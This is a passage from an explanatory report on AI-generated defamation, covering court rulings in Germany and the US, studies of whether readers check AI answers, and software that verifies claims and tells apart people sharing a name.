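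The Berlin judgment is narrower than *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, suggests. The article presents the decision as limiting Google's liability to that of an indirect contributor. But the claimant had expressly declined to argue that Google stayed inactive after learning of a violation, so the court had no reason to decide what Google must do after a complaint. The case also didn't involve an invented accusation. The imitation perfumes existed and third-party websites compared them with the originals, whereas no page had made the claims about the Munich publishers. An AI answer could be a summary of other people's content when it repeats what websites say, and the company's own statement when no website has said it.

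### American law and the question of fault

Liability under American defamation law depends more on the company's conduct. A plaintiff must generally show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement of fact to someone else, and that the defendant was at fault. If the plaintiff is a private person, fault usually means negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant communicated the statement knowing it was false or seriously doubting its truth.

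The actual malice standard is hard to apply to AI answers because usually nobody at the company has read the statement or formed any belief about it. Engineers know that the model produces some false answers, but not which ones. But a complaint about a specific answer gives someone at the company a reason to doubt it. Sergii Grybniak's allegation that false answers about him continued after notice therefore matters in his suit against Google and X.

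On 19 May 2025, the Georgia radio host Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI over false claims ChatGPT had made about him. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint. ChatGPT described Walters as the chief financial officer of a gun-rights group and said the complaint accused him of embezzling its money. Walters had never held the post, and the complaint contained no such accusation.

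報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese review of five AI defamation disputes, summarises the grounds on which OpenAI won. First, the court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, and Riehl himself did not believe it. ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the link he supplied, OpenAI warned users generally that the system made mistakes, and he had a copy of the real complaint.

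The second ground was fault. Walters had not shown what a careful AI developer would have done differently. OpenAI had presented evidence that it worked to reduce errors and warn users, and the court would not treat releasing an imperfect model as negligent in itself. It also classed Walters as a public figure because of his broadcasting, and he could not show that anyone at OpenAI knew of the false statement or doubted it.

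The last ground was the absence of damage, since Riehl published nothing and Walters admitted that the answer had caused him no loss. He also could not obtain punitive damages, partly because Georgia law requires a plaintiff to request a correction first, and he had never asked OpenAI for one.

This was a single trial court's decision, and the facts favoured OpenAI because the only known reader was a sceptical journalist who had the source document. Readers in other disputes were rarely as careful. The council that cancelled Ashley MacIsaac's concert, for example, did not check a court file.

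The suit by Wolf River Electric, the Minnesota solar company, could test the law better. A letter served with its complaint put the harm from Google's alleged defamation at $24.7 million in 2024. If the courts treat Wolf River as a private company, it will need to prove only negligence. So far the parties have argued about which court should hear the case. Google moved it to federal court, and on 9 January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to state court because Google had asked too late. 報新聞 found no later ruling on the merits as of 15 November 2026.

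Robby Starbuck's case against Google has got further. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss it, but did not decide whether Starbuck is right or whether Google is liable. Because Starbuck is a well-known commentator, he will probably have to prove actual malice.

None of the five disputes in the Taiwanese review had ended with a court ordering an AI company to pay damages. In one of them, Starbuck's earlier suit against Meta, the parties settled.

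### Section 230

American companies may also have a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It protects a forum whose users post lies, but not a service that is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information.

A company could argue that its AI only selects and shortens what other people have published, as search engines have always done with the short extracts under their links. Opponents reply that a model writes new sentences, so if an accusation appears on no web page, nobody else "provided" it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 as members of Congress, have said that it does not cover generative AI. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside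 it. Neither remark binds a court. The ruling for OpenAI did not depend on Section 230, and the Wolf River decision concerned only procedure.

The defence is probably stronger for some errors than for others. If a service accurately repeats a customer's false post about a dentist, the company has a respectable argument because the customer supplied the accusation. If the model made up the accusation, no one else provided it. Cases where the software confuses two people are harder. Other people published all the facts about the Newfoundland man's convictions, but the software attached them to the fiddler, and that connection is the defamatory part. A court might protect Google if it looked at each fact separately, but probably not if it looked at the whole sentence.

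The Munich court considered a similar defence under the EU's Digital Services Act, which limits the liability of companies that merely store other people's content. The judges denied Google this protection because they regarded the overview as Google's own content.

### Do warnings and links protect the company?

Companies also rely on what they tell readers. At the Munich hearing, Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links to check. The court held Google liable even assuming this was true. A speaker is responsible for a false statement even if the audience could have checked it.

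The judges compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. German courts recognise that some people read only the headline, so a publisher can be liable for a headline that is complete in itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The overviews about the publishers were also complete in themselves, and the judges found nothing in them to suggest that they might be unreliable. They added that if everyone had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

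The Berlin court gave the links much more weight. Together with the text extracts and preview images, they showed users that the AI was summarising other people's pages. The court in Georgia counted OpenAI's warnings in the company's favour when it considered both how a reader would understand the answer and whether OpenAI had been careful.

Some of this disagreement arises because the courts had to answer different questions. The Georgia court had to decide what one reader had reasonably understood, and specific warnings in the same conversation are stronger evidence of that than a general notice below every answer. The German judges considered a hypothetical average user and cited no measurements of how many people open the links.

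How much a link helps also depends on the kind of error. In the Munich case, readers who opened the law firm's article could have noticed that it was about another business. Links offer less protection when the software confuses two people with the same name, as in the MacIsaac case.

### What the rulings would require in practice

None of these decisions requires a company to check every answer before showing it. The Munich judgment comes closest, because if an overview is the company's own statement, the company is responsible for it as soon as a user sees it, and an injunction does not require fault. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise Google to compare each overview with its sources before displaying it. But the judges said it might be right to require a check only after notice. In every German order against an AI answer described above that gives the history of complaints, the company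 had failed to act on a complaint.

All these courts would probably accept a working process for complaints. Google's process failed in Munich, where it redirected a lawyer's letter to a form and let a similar text appear eight days later, and in Aachen, where it answered the doctor but declined to act. Pfitzer advises companies that offer AI answers to have a working procedure for review and deletion, since rejecting complaints is no longer enough.

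Such a duty is practical even at Google's scale. If Google shows 1.9 billion AI Overviews a day, as in the earlier illustration, and one in a million leads to a complaint, it would receive 1,900 complaints a day. If a reviewer spent half an hour on each, opening the sources and checking which person each one describes, the work would take 950 hours a day, or about 119 people working eight-hour days. Ten times as many complaints would require about 1,200 people, compared with the 2 million needed to spend 30 seconds reading each overview.

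Checks made after a company is notified of a false answer help only people who know about that answer. The doctor in Aachen knew because a colleague told him.

American negligence law requires the company to take reasonable care, which could include designing its system carefully before anyone complains. Under one well-known test, from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, reasonable care requires a precaution if its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*, or *B* < *P* × *L*. Courts do not apply this test mechanically, least of all in defamation cases, but it helps show what a plaintiff would have to prove.

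Say that one answer about a named person in 100,000 contains a false accusation and that the average accusation does $5,000 of damage. The expected harm is 5 cents per answer. An automatic source check that caught half of the false accusations would prevent 2.5 cents of harm per answer. If it cost 1 cent to run, leaving it out would be unreasonable by Hand's formula. (All of these figures are invented.)

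Walters did not give the court a calculation of this kind or identify a specific precaution that OpenAI had neglected. A future plaintiff might do better by naming a check that a competitor already uses and measuring how many false claims it catches. But if no company in the industry checks its answers, the plaintiff will find it harder to show that one of them fell below the usual standard.

### Would strict liability silence true answers?

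Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. The usual objection to applying it here is that companies would withhold a lot of true information to avoid a few false statements. Suppose, in the invented example, that each answer earns the company 2 cents and a careful company spends 1 cent on the check. Under a negligence rule, it keeps the other cent because it acted reasonably. Under strict liability, it must also pay for the accusations that the check misses, which cost an average of 2.5 cents per answer. It then loses 1.5 cents on each answer and does better by refusing to answer.

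Users would then lose 99,999 answers that contain no false accusation for every one that does. The lost answers would include accurate reports of a builder's fraud conviction, which a householder has good reason to want. The US Supreme Court has guarded against this danger since 1974 by barring states from imposing defamation liability without fault, at least on the media in matters of public concern. The Georgia judge thought Walters's argument would amount to liability without fault, because any company that released a model capable of error would be liable, however careful it had been.

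But the negligence rule also has a cost. The people whom the software falsely accuses bear the 2.5 cents of harm per answer, although they earn nothing from the service and could not have prevented the error.

Google raised a version of the objection in Munich, saying that liability would make AI in search impossible. The judges replied that Google had made this claim at the hearing without substantiating it. They also said that the public does not need AI Overviews in the way it needs search engines. The Federal Court of Justice had protected search engines because nobody could find anything online without them. A user who gets no overview still has the ordinary list of links, so the householder could still find a news report about the builder.

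That reply is persuasive for search, although the householder has to do more reading. It is less persuasive for a chatbot, which may have no list of results to fall back on. It is also strongest for the kind of remedy the Munich court granted. Google had to stop repeating certain false claims about two companies, but it did not have to pay for the publishers' losses or stop answering questions about companies. An order that narrow gives a company little reason to suppress true answers about anyone else.

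## Can readers be relied on to check the answers?

Most answer services show a warning and some links, and rely on readers to check the answer before acting on it. Google defended this arrangement in Munich. Mitchell and colleagues object that companies give users almost none of the tools they need to check answers. Links are one such tool, and researchers have measured how often people use them.

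### How often people open the sources

The Pew Research Center recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed 91,121 of these adults' visits to Google search pages. When a page had an AI Overview, participants clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1 per cent of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with an overview and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one.

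The 1 per cent figure may be a little low, because the Pew team counted only the first three links in each overview and collected the overviews in April, by which time some had probably changed. But even if the figure were five times as high, people would have opened no cited source on 19 visits out of 20.

Pew's comparison of pages with and without overviews has a weakness, because Google may show overviews mainly for questions that need no further reading. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, dealt with this by running a field experiment. They recruited 1,065 Americans, who installed a browser extension and then used Google as usual for two weeks. In one group the extension left the search page alone. In another it deleted every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap, and over 95 per cent of people in these two groups noticed no change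 or were unsure. (A third group had to use Google's AI Mode, and many of its members dropped out.)

On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, 38 per cent fewer than the 0.61 made by people for whom the extension had removed it. The overviews also raised the share of searches with no outside click from 54 to 72 per cent. The two groups behaved almost identically on searches that triggered no overview, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction in clicks at 39.8 per cent and reported that links inside the overviews drew about 8 per cent of all clicks.

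Both teams studied publishers' traffic, and clicks are an imperfect measure of whether readers check answers. Someone who wants to know the height of a mountain can reasonably stop at the overview. Neither team looked separately at searches for people's names. Still, a reader who opens fewer pages has fewer chances to find one that contradicts the answer, such as a court report that places the convicted MacIsaac in Newfoundland.

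### Two figures from the press

Press reports often cite two figures on whether users check AI answers. Landymore wrote in *Analysis Finds That Google's AI Overviews Are Providing Misinformation*, an article on the news site Futurism, that only 8 per cent of users double-checked an AI's answer and that people followed wrong answers nearly 80 per cent of the time. Both figures appear to come from research, but the original findings are narrower.

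The 8 per cent figure seems to come from a survey of about 1,000 American web users by Exploding Topics, a company that sells data on search trends. *The AI Trust Gap* (Martin, 2025) reports that 7.71 per cent of them said they *always* follow the links in AI Overviews. Another 10.97 per cent said they usually do, and more than 40 per cent said they rarely or never do. The press reported the people who said they always check as if they were the only ones who ever check.

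People also seem to overstate how often they click. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a survey in several countries, 33 per cent of those who had seen AI answers said they always or often click the links. If a third of Pew's panel had clicked a link on even half of their visits, the rate would have been about 16 per cent, not 1 per cent. So 8 per cent is probably far too high as a measure of how often people open a source.

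The 80 per cent figure comes from an experiment on reasoning puzzles. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Of these, 238 could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others. On puzzles where the chatbot was set to give the wrong answer, participants consulted it 52.8 per cent of the time and, when they did, followed its answer 79.8 per cent of the time. Together, these rates mean that participants followed a wrong answer from the chatbot on about 42 per cent of these puzzles.

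Even that overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people fall for the tempting answer on their own. Participants without a chatbot got 54 per cent of the puzzles wrong, while those with access to a faulty one got 68.5 per cent wrong. That increase is still substantial and is good evidence of automation bias. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 per cent, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

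Unlike the solution to a puzzle, a stranger's criminal record can't be worked out by reasoning, so readers of an accusation may depend on the answer even more than the puzzle-solvers did. But they may also take more care over someone's reputation than over a puzzle. Shaw and Nave did not test claims about people, so it is unclear which effect would be larger.

### When nothing looks wrong

A study of programmers shows in more detail how checking fails. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python, a programming language, to complete six short tasks with an AI coding agent. For each participant, the agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In two others, its code had a silent defect: it was wrong but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, the code failed the checks and a comment explained the problem. Because every participant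 faced all three conditions (a within-subject design), differences between people do not distort the comparison.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures, unsurprisingly given the comment, but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory checks, but they often chose the wrong check. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor asking the agent in general terms to check its work could reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the total should have been zero. In five cases, participants produced output that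 revealed the defect but didn't recognise what it meant.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the drop may be partly due to chance.

Some of this probably applies to claims about people. Asking a chatbot "are you sure?" resembles asking the coding agent to check its own work, and feeling confident is no sign that the check was good. But unlike a reader, the programmers had a written list of requirements and could run the code, and the researchers had told them that passing the checks did not prove it correct. They also spent an average of nearly 6 minutes on each silent defect they missed and nearly 11 on each one they caught, far longer than most people spend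 on a search summary.

Success ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another, and from 17 per cent among beginners to 57 per cent among advanced programmers, so the 39 per cent should not be read as a general detection rate. Readers need training to understand code, but not to understand a claim that someone was "convicted of fraud". Their difficulty with such a claim is finding out whether it is true.

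An answer service also has no equivalent of the failed check. The nearest thing is a cited article that turns out not to exist, but a reader discovers this only by looking for the article. In interviews before the main study, one user told Dissanayake and colleagues that such a discovery "snapped me out of it".

### Why a false accusation is hard to catch

Readers look for signs of quality, and an answer containing a false accusation usually has them. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. True details also make the accusation more convincing, because a reader who recognises the person's job and home town has confirmed two facts in the answer and may reasonably, but wrongly, trust the rest.

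A careful reader who searches for the crime may still be unable to tell whether the accusation is true. If it is false, the search finds nothing, because nobody publishes a page saying that a particular dentist has never committed fraud. The search may also find nothing if the accusation is true, because many courts do not put their records online and newspapers do not report most cases.

A search that finds nothing may do little to disprove an accusation. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader is 80 per cent sure an accusation is true because the service is usually right, then searches for ten minutes and finds no record. If the accused is a private individual whose real conviction would turn up in such a search only half the time, then before the search there was a 40 per cent chance that the accusation was true and the search would miss it (0.8 × 0.5), and a 20 per cent chance that it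 was false. The reader should therefore still be about 67 per cent sure (0.4 ÷ 0.6). If the accused is a senator whose conviction would turn up 99 per cent of the time, the same result should cut the reader's belief to about 4 per cent.

Checking answers about people works best for those who are well known, who also find it easiest to defend themselves in public. If the software has mistaken one person for another, searching can make the reader more confident in the wrong conclusion.

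### Do better displays help?

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), an interview-style study of chatbot users, one participant in five suggested that consistent citations would help, 16 per cent wanted clear warnings, and several asked for a score showing the system's confidence.

More warnings look like the least promising of these. About 82 per cent of the people in the Exploding Topics survey said they trusted AI Overviews only sometimes or never, yet few said they regularly opened the sources. Another warning that AI makes mistakes also does not help readers find the mistake in a particular answer.

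A bare link can be worse than no link if it makes an unsupported claim look well sourced. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that the cited pages did not support 11.0 per cent of the claims checked. A service could instead show the relevant passage beside the claim, so that readers don't have to open the page and search for it.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested this with 162 people. Each person judged 15 AI answers about three articles on wildlife conservation, and on average 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. One group had the whole article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third had an explanation from an AI that the researchers had told to justify the answer. The table adds an estimate of how many wrong answers each group caught, calculated from the group's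 average acceptance and accuracy.

| What people could consult | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (estimate) | Average time per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 71.5% | 74% | 45.8 seconds |
| Three matching paragraphs | 64.7% | 81% | 33.0 seconds |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 40% | 25.4 seconds |

The paragraphs saved time without making readers more likely to accept wrong answers, but readers who had them also rejected more correct answers. Readers given explanations were the fastest but the least likely to catch errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an earlier experiment with similar results. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones.

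Overall accuracy showed little of this difference. It ranged from 80.8 per cent with the explanations to 85.7 per cent with the whole article, because people who accept nearly everything do well when most answers are right. If one answer in 1,000 were false, a reader who believed all of them would be 99.9 per cent accurate but would never catch a false accusation. A company that tests a new display should therefore report how many false claims readers catch, as well as their overall accuracy.

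These results come from people who were asked to judge answers, and the analysis excluded articles for which participants had barely used the material provided. Ordinary searchers are less diligent. A passage beside the claim would at least reach people who never click. In the Munich case, it would have shown a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher. It would have helped less in the MacIsaac case, unless it also gave the convicted man's age or home town.

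Statements of uncertainty have a weaker record. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, either unlabeled or with various confidence labels, percentages or source labels. The labels slightly affected how accurate and trustworthy people thought the answer was, but these effects vanished once people learned whether it was correct. This matters little, because readers need the label before they know whether the answer is correct. A more serious limitation is that the experiment measured people's impressions, not whether they caught errors.

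Interviews with eight users suggest why the effects were small. Some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already verified the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". That user would see no need to check a false accusation shown with a high score.

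Irons and colleagues cite research in which phrases indicating that the AI might be wrong lowered people's trust and improved their accuracy. But Warren and colleagues warn that people's reactions depend heavily on how the uncertainty is phrased.

A service could also mark sentences that it cannot support. Warren and colleagues describe one experiment in which highlighting made answers easier to check and raised trust, and another in which highlighting uncertain parts reduced reliance on wrong answers but led people to reject more correct ones. That trade-off may be acceptable for a gardening tip, but an accusation is different, because a reader who sees "convicted of fraud in 2014" in orange may remember the conviction and forget the colour. If the software can detect that it has no support for such a sentence, leaving it out would be better.

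### Why the reader cannot be the only check

There is still a good case for expecting readers to check answers, because they know what they want them for and the company usually doesn't. Checking every recipe would waste time, but people seem to check more when the stakes are higher. The Reuters Institute found that many people verify AI answers about health and politics through traditional sources.

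A reader who is about to act on an accusation can also ask the accused person about it, which a company reviewer reading thousands of answers cannot easily do. A phone call to MacIsaac before the concert might have settled the matter. Anyone who cancels a contract or dismisses an employee because of a search summary has made their own decision and shares the blame for it.

But the reader usually bears little of the harm. Imagine an employer who reads in an AI answer that a job applicant was once dismissed for theft, and suppose there is a one in five chance that this is false. Checking would cost the employer $40 in staff time. If the accusation is false and the employer hires the next candidate instead, the employer loses perhaps $100, because the next candidate is nearly as good. The expected loss from not checking is therefore $20, and the employer saves money by skipping the check. If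 losing the job costs the applicant $10,000, the applicant's expected loss is $2,000. (These figures are also invented.)

People check answers more carefully when they have a reason to. In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. Participants in this group who consulted the chatbot rejected 42.3 per cent of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the group without payment or feedback. Because the researchers introduced both at once, it is unclear which mattered more. The employer in the example gets neither, because the rejected applicant rarely learns what the answer said.

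## Can software check each claim against its sources first?

Readers rarely open an answer's sources, but a service that uses retrieval already has those pages when it writes the answer. The Munich judges thought Google could compare its overviews with the linked pages, and software could do this before anyone sees the answer. This source check compares each atomic claim (a single checkable statement) with the answer's sources.

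### The five steps

Suppose someone asks about Ellen Varnley, an invented physiotherapist, and the model drafts this answer: "Ellen Varnley runs a physiotherapy clinic in Leeds, which she opened in 2011. In 2019 she received a suspended sentence for insurance fraud."

The software first splits the draft into atomic claims. This draft has four: she runs a clinic in Leeds, she opened it in 2011, she received a suspended sentence in 2019, and the offence was insurance fraud. Checking whole sentences would be less precise, because a sentence can be partly true. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information each, and that 40 per cent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Each claim must also make sense alone, so the software replaces "she" with a name.

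Next, the software looks for passages that bear on each claim. Giving the checking model whole pages takes more computation, and the irrelevant text can cause errors. The system in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) splits documents into blocks of 15 sentences and gives the model the five most relevant.

A language model then classifies the passages as supporting the claim, contradicting it or not addressing it. The model will often label an invented accusation "not addressed", as it would have in the Munich case, where the law firm's article never mentioned the publisher.

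The software must also confirm that the passage and the claim are about the same person. Early methods left out this step, which matters most when the claim is an accusation.

Finally, the software keeps the claim, rewrites it to fit the passage or deletes it. If the page reports only a charge, "convicted of fraud" becomes "charged with fraud". A rewritten sentence needs another check, because the model can introduce a new error while fixing the old one.

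### Where the method came from

FActScore was designed in 2023 to grade language models, not to screen their answers. Min and colleagues asked models for biographies of 183 people and compared every claim with Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 58 per cent of the claims from ChatGPT at the time and 71.5 per cent of those from Perplexity, which could search the web. ChatGPT's share of supported claims fell from 80 per cent to 16 per cent as the people became rarer in training text.

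Checking by hand cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. At its best, it estimated a model's overall percentage of supported facts to within two points, but it was less reliable on individual facts. That is a serious weakness in a filter, because each error either deletes a true statement or lets a false one through, instead of cancelling out as errors in opposite directions do in an average.

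SAFE (2024) searches Google instead of Wikipedia. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), it rewrites each fact so that it stands alone, then runs up to five rounds of searches before giving a verdict. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced BAFE, a cheaper method that tries a Wikipedia page first and runs a single Google search only if that fails. They compared the verdicts of all three methods with the majority view of three people on 786 biographical facts.

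| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70% | $0.02 | 40 seconds |
| SAFE | 84% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | 89% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

SAFE did worse than BAFE despite searching more. Zhao and colleagues blame repetitive results and short web extracts that lacked context.

### How accurate are current verifiers?

The main public test for verifiers is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people labelled whether a supplied document supports a claim. Its leaderboard ranks systems by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

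Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that a system combining three models scored 79.5 per cent, statistically tied with the best entry on the leaderboard in mid-November 2026. They founded the company that sells the system, but they have published its verdict on each of the 29,320 test claims, so others can recompute the score.

| Where the claims come from | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught |
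|---|---|---|
| All 11 datasets (average) | 81.9% | 77.2% |
| AI search engines (ClaimVerify) | 85.8% | 69.2% |
| Models given documents (RAGTruth) | 84.9% | 90.8% |
| Summaries of news articles (AggreFact-CNN) | 95.0% | 57.9% |

ClaimVerify is probably the closest to an AI Overview, and the system missed almost a third of its unsupported claims. The news figure rests on only 57 unsupported claims, but it is worrying because the summaries were mostly right, with one wrong detail such as two sides swapped or a wrong quantity. An otherwise accurate account of Sergii Grybniak's settlement that wrongly added a court finding of fraud would contain a similar error.

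A check's recall is the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Its precision is the share of its flags that are correct, which depends on how common unsupported claims are. If 11 per cent of claims lack support, as Xu and colleagues found for AI Overviews, then 1,000 claims include 110 unsupported ones. At the average rates in the table, the check would catch 85 of them and wrongly flag 161 supported claims, so only about one flag in three would be correct.

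Those mistakes add up over a whole answer. Xu and colleagues' totals suggest about 13 claims per overview. If the software kept each supported claim with a probability of 0.819, and its errors were independent, it would keep all the claims in an answer with 13 supported claims only 7 per cent of the time (0.819 to the power of 13). A service that deleted everything its verifier flagged would remove supported claims from most of its good answers.

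Verifiers can also be too strict outside the benchmark. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026) used a verifier called HallOumi to check AI Overviews about health and compared 100 of its verdicts with their own. They agreed with HallOumi on 81. In 16 of the other 19 cases, it had rejected a statement that they considered supported.

Some studies report much better results. In *FineVerify* (2026), human reviewers agreed with about 96 per cent of 266 verdicts from two models. But those verdicts covered only 20 candidate answers, and reviewers who see a machine's verdict first may be inclined to accept it.

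The benchmarks also have faults. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) finds that a high score on LLM-AggreFact mostly reflects an ability to locate and match text, and that the most common error on general topics comes from overlapping words. Human labels can be wrong too. *DeepFact* (2026), which built a test from AI research reports, raised the accuracy of its labels from 60.8 to 90.9 per cent over three rounds of audits. Some of a verifier's apparent mistakes may therefore be errors in the labels.

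### Cost and delay

The verifier in *DEER* (2025) cost $0.95 per 1,000 claims and was right 77 per cent of the time. At that price, checking 13 claims costs about 1.2 cents. Checking that many in each of the 1.9 billion AI Overviews a day from the earlier illustration would cost about $23 million a day, or $8.6 billion a year. Google would presumably pay less because it runs its own models.

The cost falls sharply if the service checks only overviews that accuse a named person. If one overview in 1,000 did so, checking all the claims in those overviews would cost about $23,000 a day, plus the small cost of a filter to find them.

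Checking an answer against the pages it was based on costs less than searching for new evidence, because it needs no web searches. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), an AI agent checked articles that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written. Each article cost 1.4 cents to write and about 18 cents to check, and web searches made up nearly two-thirds of the checking cost.

Seven minutes is far too long for a search page, but much of that time comes from checking facts one at a time. Software can check them all at once, so the wait depends mainly on the slowest claim. VeriFastScore trains a small model to extract and verify all the claims in roughly one pass, according to *ElementCheck* (2026). Services can also use a fast model for easy claims. Hobbs and Hinson's two fast models settled 20 per cent of the test claims without the slower third model, and were right on 98.7 per cent of those.

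Chatbots usually display words as the model produces them, so checking claims before display would delay the answer. To limit the delay, they could hold back only the sentence with the accusation and show the rest.

### When every sentence has a source

The draft about Ellen Varnley combines facts about two women with that name, but it would pass a test that only checks whether each claim has a supporting source. The website of one woman's clinic gives its location and opening date, and a 2019 news report describes the other woman's suspended sentence for insurance fraud.

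| Detail | Clinic's website | News report | Could they be the same woman? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Ellen Varnley | Ellen Varnley | Yes |
| Age | Qualified in 1996 | 34 years old in 2019 | No, she would have qualified at 11 or 12 |
| Place | Leeds | Bristol | Perhaps, since people move |
| Occupation | Physiotherapist | Bookkeeper | Perhaps, since people change jobs |
| Identifier | Professional registration number | None | Unknown |

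The website doesn't state her age, so the software has to work out from the year she qualified that she cannot have been 34 in 2019. It then has to delete both claims about the fraud, because the ages don't match. A registration number on both pages would have been even better evidence, but news reports seldom print one.

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) reports real examples of this failure. An older model, Llama-2-13b-chat, wrote a biography of Dick Hanley that combined the birth date of a swimmer with the death date of an American football figure. The biography got a perfect FActScore because Wikipedia supported every fact, even though the man it described never existed.

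Their remedy is to group the facts that a reader would take to be about one person, find the Wikipedia page that best fits the group, and check the whole group against that page alone. When people checked 100 biographies of people with ambiguous names this way, the same model's score fell from 94.8 to 78.4 per cent. An automatic version gave 86.4 per cent, so the software missed some cases where facts about different people were mixed. ChatGPT scored higher, at 92.1 per cent in the human check, because it usually wrote a separate biography for each person.

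Another approach is to put the identifying details into the claim. *Molecular Facts* (2024) tests ways of adding a place, occupation or period to claims about people with similar names. The claim "Ellen Varnley, the Leeds physiotherapist, received a suspended sentence" would fail even an ordinary support test, because the news report describes a bookkeeper from Bristol.

It is harder to tell who a report is about if it gives only a name. Suppose 20 adults in the country are called Ellen Varnley and each is equally likely to be the one in the report. The chance that she is the physiotherapist is then 1 in 20, or odds of 1 to 19. If the report adds that she lives in Leeds, as the physiotherapist does, and one adult in 80 lives there, the odds become 80 to 19, a probability of 81 per cent. If her exact age also matches, and one adult in 50 is that age, the odds become 4,000 to 19, or 99.5 per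 cent.

If 2,000 adults share the name, however, the same two matches give only 67 per cent. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that both pages are accurate and that place and age are independent. A fixed rule such as "two details must match" is therefore too weak for common names.

The software should leave the accusation out when there are too few details to identify the person. *Follow the Entities* (2026) instructs the model in its document-search system not to treat a similar name as proof of identity, and to leave a case unresolved if it cannot distinguish the candidates. The tool *mimeo* (2026), which collects an expert's public work, asks the user to choose when a name is ambiguous, and stops if no user is present. An answer service could also ask, "Do you mean the physiotherapist in Leeds?", but only if it has noticed that two women share the name.

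### How well can software tell people apart?

Entity disambiguation is the task of deciding which person, place or company a text is about. Matching by name alone is unreliable when different things share a name, such as *Romeo and Juliet* the play and the ballet. In *HELEA* (2026), it was right on only 41 to 46 per cent of pairs in tests full of such cases.

Language models do much better because they can use the surrounding text. Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Don't Train*, gave models a passage with a name in it and up to 16 candidate entries from Wikipedia. With the best search method, GPT-5.4-mini scored about 98 out of 100 on distinctive names and 84 when something better known had the same name. Some of its errors were crude, such as taking "England" to mean the country instead of the team in several passages about football matches.

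Most private people are not in Wikipedia, so the more relevant result comes from cases where the right candidate was missing from the list. The models could answer that none of the candidates fitted, but GPT-5.4-mini did so in at most 45 per cent of these cases and the best model in 56 per cent. In the rest, they chose a wrong entry. A service that found pages about only one of the two Varnleys might make the same mistake.

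Descriptions help software tell apart entities that share a name. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) built a database of 1.6 million entities, each with a short description that the software used to decide whether a new mention referred to it. They checked 100 cases where the software had matched a mention to an entry with the same name, and 98 were right. That error rate may be acceptable for an encyclopaedia but is high for criminal records.

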